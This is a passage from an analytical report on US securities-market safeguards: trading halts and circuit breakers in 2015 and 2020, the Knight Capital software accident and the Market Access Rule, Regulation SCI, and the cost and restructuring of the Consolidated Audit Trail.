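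The halts then slowed the correction. A dealer cannot buy an underpriced fund while trading in it is paused, and one who has already sold the basket cannot complete the trade until the pause ends. When a pause ended, NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many of these funds, kept the reopening price within a collar, a range around the last price. Suppose the collar was 10 percent and the $70 fund could recover only at reopenings. It would reopen at $77, $84.70 and $93.17, and get back to $100 only after a fourth pause, at least 20 minutes after the first began. The LULD bands were also twice as wide in the first minutes of the day as later in the morning, so a price could fall further in one step than it could later rise.

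ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the halts had worked but the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules had not. It had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than its members' funds, but the exchanges later made changes that addressed the same weakness.

*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by SEC researchers Gerig and Murphy, examines why some funds paused and others did not. The pauses followed both a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of willing buyers and sellers. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were much more likely to pause, probably because investors sold them to get out of the whole market quickly. Funds whose shares normally changed hands less often were also more likely to pause. These factors separated otherwise similar funds quite well, so the pauses were not random, and better reopening rules alone would not have prevented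 the first halts.

The market-wide breaker did not trip because the index it relied on included out-of-date prices. The company that calculates the S&P 500 used prices from the exchange that lists each share. Until the New York Stock Exchange opened a share, the index counted it at Friday's closing price. The published index therefore never fell more than 5.2 percent, while SPY's basket, valued at live prices, fell 8 percent, past the 7 percent trigger.

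The SEC published its note on 29 December 2015, according to the law firm Katten. The NYSE widened its collars, made halts extend automatically, published price information earlier before the opening and stopped accepting stop-loss orders. Broader changes took longer. In September 2016, more than a year after the event, the SEC's chair was still describing planned changes to LULD (Markets Media, *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks*, 2016). The exchanges did not drop the double-width opening bands for some securities until 24 February 2020. They later proposed an amendment to the LULD Plan that would have given nearly all exchange-traded products the narrower bands that many already had, but the SEC rejected it in September 2024.

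### Four halts in March 2020

Two weeks after the change to the opening bands, fear of COVID-19 set off the market-wide breaker for the first time since 1997. It tripped four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7 percent level.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the S&P 500 that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
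| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On 16 March most shares in the index had not yet completed their opening auctions, but this time that did not prevent the breaker from halting trading one second after the opening.

The MWCB Working Group, which was judging a rule that its own members ran, concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. Exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, which is good evidence that the halts worked mechanically. The evidence that they calmed the market is weaker. Price quotes became steadier after each reopening, but they might have done so without a halt, because the first minutes after the opening are usually the most volatile of the day.

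The review did find faults in how markets coordinated the halts. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its futures by hand about a minute later, by which time some 4,400 contracts had traded. Thirty-two years earlier, the Brady report had called for coordinated halts. From October 2020, index futures would reopen five minutes before shares after a halt, so that traders could use futures prices as a guide in the shares' reopening auctions.

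The halts also tested a repair made after 2015. Some exchanges extended an auction when its price would have fallen outside the collar, but Nasdaq did not. After the March reopenings, exchange-traded products with this protection were less likely to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes than products without it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but Nasdaq later adopted the same method.

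The exchanges had found other faults through drills. In 2019, while preparing to rehearse the morning after a 20 percent fall, they discovered that they had planned to reopen in different ways. They also learned that one of the main data feeds would have rejected official closing prices sent during a halt. They corrected both faults in March 2020.

### Whether a halt hastens the selling

The prospect of a halt could cause the fall that the halt is meant to interrupt. An investor who expects trading to stop once the market has fallen 7 percent may sell at 6 percent, while it is still possible, and enough such sales would trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

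The events of 1997 offer some support for a magnet effect. The Dow came within seven points of the first trigger at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, so the first halt did not clearly pull prices toward it. After trading reopened, however, S&P 500 shares fell by 0.10 percent a minute, compared with 0.03 percent in the hour and a half before the first halt. Traders had more reason to sell quickly because the second halt would close the market for the day. Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought there had probably been some magnet effect, but did not draw a firm conclusion from one volatile afternoon.

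In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended raising the American trigger back to 10 percent, citing evidence from China, where selling had intensified as the market neared a 7 percent limit. Chen, a finance professor at MIT Sloan, and colleagues later modeled a market with and without a breaker in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model the breaker generally lowers share prices, which would make sense if investors pay less for shares they may be unable to sell when they most want to. Chen also doubted whether the market had needed so many pauses in March 2020, when it was absorbing "a major fundamental shock".

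The MWCB Working Group replied by citing that month's record. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent and reversed before reaching the trigger. On 16 March it fell 12.18 percent without reaching the 13 percent trigger. Two near misses are weak evidence, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving little time for a rush to sell. The halt on 18 March is a better test because the market had been falling since about 10:45 a.m. In the last minutes before that halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to January's level for most types of security. The one member who had also served on the 2016 subcommittee no longer saw a need for a 10 percent trigger.

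The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, used detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back just before the March halts. For a 15-minute halt, the evidence against a magnet effect is now stronger than the evidence for it. That evidence may not apply to the 20 percent trigger, because it would close the market for the day, as the second halt did in 1997. The 20 percent trigger has never tripped, and the MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

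### Why this rule improved

Regulators could easily see when this rule failed. A halt has a public threshold and an exact time, so anyone can check whether it happened and argue about whether it should have. Sarao's spoofing produced no such signal and lasted for years. A circuit breaker works regardless of why prices fall, so most revisions only had to change a number.

The trigger levels improved less than the long record of revisions suggests. The first trigger went from 12 percent in 1988 to about 4.5 percent in 1997, then to 10 percent and finally to 7, and each change was largely a reaction to the last failure. The design of the halts improved more clearly, with triggers set in percentages instead of points and reopening auctions that wait for a balanced price. The halts depend on harm showing up in a price within seconds and on every venue obeying the same signal. Proposals for halts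 on AI trading would also have to ensure both conditions.

Explaining an event took months. The Brady report came 81 days after the 1987 crash, and the SEC's note came 127 days after 24 August 2015. The rule changed a year after the 1987 crash, less than six months after the needless halts of 1997, and just over two years after the flash crash, although pauses for single shares came sooner. Real tests took far longer to come. The original market-wide breaker had its first after nine years, the 1998 version after twelve, and the 2012 version after almost eight.

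LULD is used much more often, with an average of 43 pauses per trading day in 2025, and the exchanges report on it every year. These reports are not always careful. The LULD Plan Operating Committee sent its 2025 report to the SEC with division-by-zero errors still in its comparison tables.

Regulators have planned a test of price limits for overnight trading from the start. American exchanges were due to begin trading through the night on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands of 20 percent between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., without automatic pauses. The exchanges chose 20 percent because existing overnight venues used it. They will collect evidence under these bands before proposing permanent ones, which they expect to move with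 prices as the daytime bands do, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Their first report on a full quarter of overnight trading should cover January to March 2027.

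## Knight Capital, 2012: a failure under a rule already in force

On 1 August 2012, two months after the SEC approved the new circuit breakers, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital traded shares that no customer had asked for. It ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC already had a rule meant to stop this kind of accident, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate of compliance with it that March.

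### What the Market Access Rule requires

The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or alternative trading system. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the flash crash. The agency was mainly worried about "naked" access, a form of sponsored access in which nobody checked customers' orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them until later.

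The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, gives the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Twenty-one months before Knight's accident, the SEC had described one much like it and chosen automatic pre-trade controls as the remedy.

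The rule requires two kinds of financial control. The first limits exposure. A broker must set a capital threshold for its own trading and a credit threshold for each customer, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The SEC insisted on counting orders as soon as they are sent, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before anyone reviews its trades. Some firms had wanted to count only completed trades. A broker may discount orders that are unlikely to trade if it has a reasonable model for doing so. The second kind must catch apparent mistakes, such as a price far from the market's, an unusually large quantity or a duplicate order.

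Brokers must run these controls themselves and may not rely on a customer's assurances. They must also describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Some firms asked for another officer or an outside firm to do this, but the SEC wanted the most senior manager to be responsible. Its cost estimate allowed five hours of the chief executive's time a year. The broker keeps the certificate on file, and examiners can ask to see it.

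The SEC let each broker choose its own limits, provided the controls were "reasonably designed". It estimated that the rule would cover about 1,375 brokers, and that 95 percent of them would only need to upgrade existing systems. The 95 percent figure was probably too optimistic. Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011, but the SEC postponed the exposure limits until 30 November. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2011), trade groups had said that many brokers did not yet have controls of this type. By August 2012 the whole rule had been in force for eight months.

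### One server out of eight

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account of the accident. The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' parent orders into smaller child orders and sent them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which then had no working way to stop.

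This did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on. Then the New York Stock Exchange planned to open a program for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server. A technician began installing the new code in stages on 27 July but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

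At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, pre-market orders began to trigger automatic emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's systems sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not send that information to SMARS. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order and 1,500 trades a second.

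Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible repair. Knight had not told its staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The staff needed a kill switch, which stops one firm's or one system's activity at once, and permission to use it before they understood the fault.

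Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 other stocks, and would have to buy them. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

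### How quickly a limit would have worked

The unwanted shares collected in an internal account called the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had given this account a limit of $2 million, counting purchases and short sales together, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Suppose that it had been, and that the position grew at a steady rate:

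($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that rate the account would have reached its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. This is a simplification, because the position did not grow steadily and probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was at fault. It also leaves out any trades the account already held and the time a block takes to act. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, the account would have reached the limit in less than a minute and a half.

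Knight might have had good reasons not to make such a low limit automatic. The account held trades from several sources, and a firm that handled a tenth of the market could have exceeded $2 million on an ordinary day. But even an automatic limit of $200 million would have stopped the trading after about 81 seconds at the average rate. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its final position. At the same ratio, a $200 million position would have cost it about $14 million, so making the limit automatic mattered much more than choosing the exact number.

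Knight instead relied on people watching its main monitoring tool, PMON, which displayed positions after trades had taken place. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened, but PMON did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed trades from different sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new trades came from.

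The firm did have automatic controls elsewhere. One kept orders within 9.5 percent of the market price, but it did not cover orders, such as these 212, that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. Other checks examined orders before they reached SMARS, so they could not catch an error that SMARS introduced. Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, so the firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown.

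### What the chief executive certified

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule's requirements. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, a method unlikely to reveal missing controls. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

The written description was also incomplete. An early version omitted the group that traded with Knight's own money, and the firm did not add one of its market-making desks until July 2012. Employees disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to record that they existed.

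Knight had a warning in October 2011, when the same market-making desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. On Monday morning the desk quoted prices based on that data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders, and the SEC later criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

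In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. It should have stated that the controls themselves complied, and the SEC counted the difference as a violation, though it accepted that this was a drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake, and all of them believed that Knight complied. Better wording would not have helped, because the controls were weak and the certificate would then have been false.

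Requiring a signature may discourage managers from lying, but nobody at Knight seems to have lied. The signature was only as reliable as the reviews behind it, which had not covered the router. The certificate also gave the SEC no warning, since it stayed in Knight's files. One failure among some 1,375 brokers does not prove that certification is useless. Other chief executives may have ordered better checks before they signed, and accidents that controls prevented would go unnoticed. But the case is strong evidence that a regulator should not treat signed certificates as proof that the controls work.

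### What enforcement added

The SEC (2013) announced on 16 October 2013 that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost the firm, so it probably added little to Knight's incentive to avoid another.

The other terms were more useful. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls, and the consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. Regulators would therefore receive an outside assessment of Knight, but not of other brokers. The case also clarified the rule for those brokers by establishing that a broker needs controls at the last point before orders reach the market, and that a screen watched by staff does not count as an automatic threshold.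 Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said firms had to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. In April 2014, SEC staff published further guidance in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls*.

The SEC also did not have to prove that anyone meant to break the rule. It found that Knight had violated it "willfully", but in this area of law the word means only that a firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew this was illegal. A regulator can therefore enforce a duty to have controls without proving scienter, and the duty applies to a broker whether an order comes from a person, a trading algorithm or an AI agent.

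More than a decade later, examiners still found some of the same weaknesses at other brokers. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists firms that exempted some order types from their price checks, much as Knight's price limit did not cover orders for the opening auction. Some brokers relied on separate control systems without considering their combined exposure. Others used a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked, or did not document their annual review. FINRA does not report how many firms had each problem, so the findings do not show whether brokers in general have improved.

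Penalties for such weaknesses can be small when no disaster follows. FINRA fined Morgan Stanley $1 million over unclear order controls and poor documentation (Dale, 2024, in Compliance Week). The exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000, partly because the firm had no adequate system until July 2025 for reviewing traders' decisions to override a warning, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the firm's price check was set at 5 percent, although the exchange's guideline for an obvious error was 3 percent, and the firm gave no reasonable explanation for the difference.

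Such cases may also become rarer. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, the lawyer Gerald Hodgkins argues that the agency's decision to put fraud ahead of technical violations has sharply reduced enforcement. This policy is likely to reduce enforcement of the Market Access Rule, because a broker can break the rule for years without defrauding or harming anyone.

### Regulation SCI and the brokers it leaves out

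The SEC responded more broadly to software failures with Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, which it adopted in 2014. WatersTechnology's *SEC Mandates Regular Testing of Technology* recounts that the agency proposed it after the flash crash, Knight's accident and breakdowns at the exchange operators BATS and Nasdaq. The regulation requires covered organizations to have security policies, fix problems in their systems and test their disaster recovery plans, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Looks to Overhaul Regs SCI, SP*.

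According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Major New Cybersecurity Rules for Market Participants* (2023), the regulation covers most self-regulatory organizations, such as exchanges, and some alternative trading systems. It does not cover a broker just for being large, so a firm like Knight could fall outside it, even though Knight's accident helped prompt the regulation. This makes some sense, because customers can switch brokers more easily than the market can replace an exchange, and brokers were already subject to the Market Access Rule. But a broker that handles a tenth of all share trading can disrupt prices for everyone, as Knight did.

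In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to large brokers, certain clearing agencies and databases of derivatives trades, according to RegAlert's summary, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023). Organizations under the regulation would also have had to test what would happen if an outside supplier became unavailable. The proposal was one of many the SEC issued under its chair Gary Gensler, who had led the CFTC during the flash crash. Opponents of his market proposals called them unnecessary and complained that the agency had not studied how they would interact, according to the legal blog freewritings.law.

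The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with thirteen others. The law firm Proskauer notes that any future attempt must begin with a new proposal and new public comment. Large brokers therefore remain outside the regulation unless they also run a trading system it covers.

Wider coverage might not have achieved much by itself. OTC Link, a broker whose trading systems handle shares that are not listed on an exchange, is already subject to Regulation SCI. SEC examiners found the same weakness in its policy on access to its systems in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and the firm had still not formally adopted a policy in fiscal year 2023, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *SEC Flagged OTC Link's Access-Control Problem in 2016* (2026). The SEC censured the firm and fined it $575,000 in September 2026 (Newsfile, *SEC Censures OTC Link LLC for Repeated Compliance Failures*, 2026).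 Outside examiners found a problem that a firm might have missed or excused in its own review, but the penalty came ten years after they first found it.

### How far regulators got

The SEC concluded that Knight's weak controls had broken the rule since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the accident, but they apparently came to light only because of the loss. The SEC published its full explanation 441 days after the accident. This took much longer than the report on the flash crash, although the investigators had only one firm to examine. But they traced the failure to specific pieces of code and missing checks, and they did not have to guess what other traders had been doing.

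Regulators changed how they applied their rules for brokers more than they changed the rules themselves. They enforced the Market Access Rule and explained it better, while the main new regulation applied to exchanges and other trading venues. Nearly thirteen years after the accident, the SEC abandoned its attempt to extend that regulation to large brokers.

The fourth step, testing, is the least complete. Examiners can check whether a broker has controls and reasonable limits, but this does not show how much a faulty program could trade before the controls stopped it. A broker could find out by running a deliberately faulty router in a simulated market and measuring the position it builds up. European law later required firms to test their trading algorithms before using them. In the United States, FINRA recommends, as an effective practice, that brokers check whether their automatic blocks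 trigger, but it does not report how many do.

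## The Consolidated Audit Trail: building the means to see the market, then cutting it back

Investigators could reconstruct Knight's accident largely from one firm's records. The flash crash had spread across many exchanges, dark pools and brokers, and the SEC concluded that it could not fully analyse the day with the audit trails it had. Its remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, a database meant to hold the history of every order in American shares and options. The SEC made the exchanges and FINRA responsible for building it, and they did not finish until July 2024. By April 2026 the SEC was asking the public whether to replace it.

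### What regulators could not see in 2010

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older records. Investigators had long asked brokers for trading data on blue paper forms called blue sheets, which became electronic in the late 1980s. Blue sheets list only completed trades, so they don't help investigators find a spoofer like Sarao.

A second system, the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), did record orders. FINRA's predecessor built it under a 1996 settlement with the SEC. It covered only Nasdaq-listed shares at first, and FINRA extended it to all exchange-listed shares after the flash crash. The options exchanges had a separate audit trail, which also resulted from a settlement. Each exchange also kept its own records.

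Combining these sources was slow and prone to error. Staff had to translate them into one format and then match entries that often had no field in common. The sources had no common customer identifier, so an investor with accounts at three brokers looked like three investors. Firms' clocks were also out of sync. If one ran half a second ahead of another, a trader's reaction could appear to come before the order that prompted it.

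While the exchanges planned the new trail, the SEC bought a quicker, partial substitute. Its Market Information Data Analytics System, or MIDAS, collects the public feeds of quotes and trades and the more detailed feeds that exchanges sell. Staff can use it to study how prices and orders changed on each exchange, but not to follow one order from the customer's broker through several venues.

### How the trail follows an order

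Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell a million shares. The broker reports to the CAT that it has received the order, then reports each child order it creates and its destination. If a child order for 500 shares goes to an exchange, the exchange reports receiving it, and later reports any trade, change or cancellation. Each firm uses its own order numbers, so the company that runs the database matches the broker's report of sending the order with the exchange's report of receiving it. It continues until every event is connected, then gives the whole chain a single identifier. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain approach".

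The CAT also gives each customer a code that stays the same at every broker, so an investigator can see when a customer who cancelled a large sell order at one broker was buying the same share through another. The code contains no name, so the investigator has to ask a broker who the customer is.

Regulators can use the trail to reconstruct events, but not to stop them as they happen. They now get raw data two days after a trade and linked data six days after. The recorded order of events is also inexact. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC wants most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two clocks that meet this standard can still differ by 100 milliseconds, long enough for Knight's router to have made about 150 trades.

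A bigger gap is that the CAT does not cover futures. It would have included neither the fund's sale of E-Minis nor Sarao's spoofing. To reconstruct another crash that began in Chicago's futures market, staff would still have to combine the SEC's records with the CFTC's. The trail also starts when a broker receives or creates an order, so it does not show how a customer's software decided to trade. An activity log for an AI agent would have to record how the agent made its decisions.

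### Fourteen years of work

The SEC proposed the CAT on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash and four months before the final report on it. The agency adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in July 2012. According to the SEC's page on *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*, the exchanges and FINRA could decide how firms would report, but they had to agree on a joint plan first, and the SEC did not approve one until November 2016.

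The exchanges then hired a contractor, Thesys, and replaced it with a FINRA subsidiary in 2019. According to Markets Media's *SEC Proposes Transparency Accountability to CAT*, Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, tried to end the delays by proposing four deadlines. If the exchanges missed them, they would be allowed to recover less of their spending through fees. In April 2020 the SEC let brokers start reporting in five phases. FINRA shut down OATS in September 2021, and on 15 July 2024 the exchanges told the SEC that the CAT was complete.

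The SEC had given the job to competing companies that had not asked for it and that at first paid for all of it. This probably explains much of the delay, since the SEC could not easily make the exchanges work quickly on a database it had ordered them to build.

### What it cost

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The SEC puts the original 2025 budget at more than $248 million, about four and a half times as much. CAT LLC (2026), the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the database, puts it at about $249 million in a letter to the agency. Both figures are budgeted amounts from before that year's savings, not actual spending.

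CAT LLC attributes most of the overrun to trading volume. The 2016 estimate was based on 58 billion records a day, but the CAT received an average of 788 billion a day in the first quarter of 2026, with a peak of 1.1 trillion. Options account for some of the growth. SEC staff counted a median of 8.8 billion options quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The exchanges have an interest in blaming the forecast, but simple arithmetic supports them. With 252 trading days in a year:

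2016 estimate: $55.8 million ÷ 14.6 trillion records ≈ $3.82 per million records

2026 budget: $147 million ÷ 199 trillion records ≈ $0.74 per million records

Each record now costs about a fifth of what the SEC expected. Computing has become cheaper since 2016 and the 2026 figure includes recent cuts, so the lower cost per record doesn't prove that the exchanges ran the CAT efficiently. But better management alone could hardly have kept the total near $55.8 million with more than thirteen times as many records. Under the original plan, regulators' bill grew whenever markets got busier.

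### The objections and the replies

Brokers object most to paying for a system they do not control. SIFMA, a trade body for large brokers and banks, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that its members bear most of the cost but have no say in the spending. It adds that the SEC, the main beneficiary, has no incentive to economise. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs the CAT, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, and critics say this gives groups that own several exchanges too much influence. The membership list in CAT LLC's letter supports this criticism, since companies belonging to Cboe, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange made up 17 of the 28 members in June 2026, enough for a majority.

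CAT LLC replies that the exchanges have had to carry much of the risk. They lent the project $915 million without interest, and most of it has not been repaid. They also say the SEC delayed or withdrew earlier efforts to cut costs, and that they had to sue the agency over its most expensive interpretations of the plan.

Critics object on privacy grounds that a government database of everyone's trades invites surveillance and theft. The American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the opposition, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Some critics also question whether collecting this data is compatible with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. SIFMA worries more about security, because it understands that regulators can download large parts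 of the database into their own systems, where each copy is another target for theft.

In July 2026 the association drew a new argument from a leak of case files at the SEC, as *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) describes. The files were not CAT data, so the leak is weak evidence about the database's security. It is better evidence of how well the SEC protects confidential information, which matters more if the agency takes over the CAT.

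Defenders of the trail stress what regulators can do with it. CAT LLC cites a December 2022 case in which the SEC used CAT data to uncover front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's orders, that had made at least $47 million over several years. SEC staff also used the data for a 2026 study of how the options market had changed. Investigators use the records of cancelled orders to look for spoofing. The SEC has also used the data when writing major rules, a practice SIFMA calls "very problematic" in *Government in the Dark*. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT further and reminded it of the flash crash.

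These examples show that the CAT is useful, but not that it is worth its price. One $47 million scheme is small compared with an annual budget of $248 million, though the comparison leaves out any fraud that the trail deters. The CAT's defenders are at a disadvantage in a dispute over money because its costs appear in audited accounts, while much of its benefit consists of cases that would have taken longer or never begun without it.

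### Names, money and old records

The SEC dealt with the privacy objection by removing personal details in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers, birth dates and individuals' account numbers. In February 2025, seven months after the CAT was complete, it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the details they already held.

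Regulators still need names when they investigate someone, so they request them from brokers, often through the blue-sheet system that the CAT was supposed to replace. Katten notes that critics say blue sheets transmit Social Security numbers without encryption. The change made a breach of the CAT less dangerous, but it also extended the use of an older system that SIFMA considers much less secure.

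In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the 2023 plan for funding the audit trail, in a case brought by the trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association. The SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The court put its decision on hold so that the agency could do an economic analysis, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported. The ruling was about who pays and did not decide whether the SEC may collect the data. Under a two-year replacement approved in March 2026, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee on a trade. The association challenged that plan in court within days.

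Meanwhile, the SEC cut the cost of the audit trail. It granted a first set of exemptions in September 2025 and approved a second round of cuts in March 2026, which it expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The 2026 budget is now about $147 million, roughly $102 million less than the original 2025 budget.

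The largest saving in the March round, $23.5 million to $32 million a year, comes from deleting old data. The exchanges may now delete most records after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. This will hamper slow investigations most. If a case about shares took as long as Sarao's, almost five years, the exchanges could delete the trail's records of the day before anyone was charged, unless an investigator had saved a copy. The official reconstruction of the crash took nearly five months, so another of that length would finish only about a month before the options quotes could be deleted.

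The SEC did refuse some cuts. It kept the coded customer numbers, although dropping them would have saved $6.5 million to $9 million. Even an industry group that represents brokers on technical matters said that dropping them would remove the CAT's "core function". The SEC has so far given up names and history to keep its ability to follow a customer across the market.

### Whether the trail will last

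In its concept release of 16 April 2026, the SEC asked whether regulators need the CAT, whether older sources could replace it and whether to build a different trail instead. CAT LLC replied that there was nothing to fall back on, because OATS had closed in 2021 and regulators had built their surveillance around CAT data. It added that brokers had rebuilt their own systems to report to the CAT, and that starting again would waste the money they had spent.

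By August the debate had moved from whether to keep the CAT to who should run it. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, told the exchanges that he had asked staff to draft a repeal of Rule 613 and a plan for the SEC to run the CAT with the existing technology. He did not expect the transition to finish before late 2027. The SEC proposed the change on 20 November 2026. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the agency or a company it chose, and Congress would fund the system. SIFMA supports the proposal (Traders Magazine, *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026), as does the American Securities Association. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

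The proposal would fix a fault, since the agency that decides what data to collect would have to ask for the money. But it would expose the CAT to yearly budget decisions. CAT LLC asked what would happen to market oversight if Congress provided too little, and noted that Congress had recently abolished the SEC's reserve fund. Members of Congress had already complained about the trail's scope, security and funding in a February 2026 letter published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026). Heavy trading raises the cost of the database, so funding could fall short when regulators need the database most.

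The record so far suggests that a capability built after a crisis can outlast the alarm that produced it, but mainly because people have come to depend on it. The CAT was finished fourteen years after the flash crash, and within two years the SEC had cut the trail's budget by two-fifths and asked whether to replace it. The closure of OATS and the money that firms had already spent on reporting protected the trail. A half-built system would have had neither protection, so the slow construction put the trail itself at risk, as well as leaving regulators to work without the data.

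The SEC took the first two of the four steps quickly. It recognised its blind spot within three weeks of the crash, probably because staff had known about the scattered records for years. Its diagnosis was sound for shares and options, though the gap between shares and futures remained. Changing the rule took two years, and implementing it took another twelve.

Testing of the audit trail has lagged. The two uses that CAT LLC cites are an investigation and a market study, and neither required staff to explain a crash quickly. The SEC could choose a volatile day, add the CFTC's futures records and measure how long its staff take to reconstruct what happened. Repeating the exercise after each round of cost-saving cuts would show whether the cuts had slowed them down, and by how much.

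## Rules on the algorithms themselves: an American proposal dropped and a European regime adopted

An audit trail can show regulators what a trading program did, but not the instructions it followed. In 2015 the CFTC proposed rules for the programs themselves, including a power to read their source code, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020. European lawmakers chose a course between reading the code and watching the orders by regulating how firms test and control their algorithms. A mistaken sale in London in May 2022 showed that those rules left much to the firms.

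### Regulation Automated Trading

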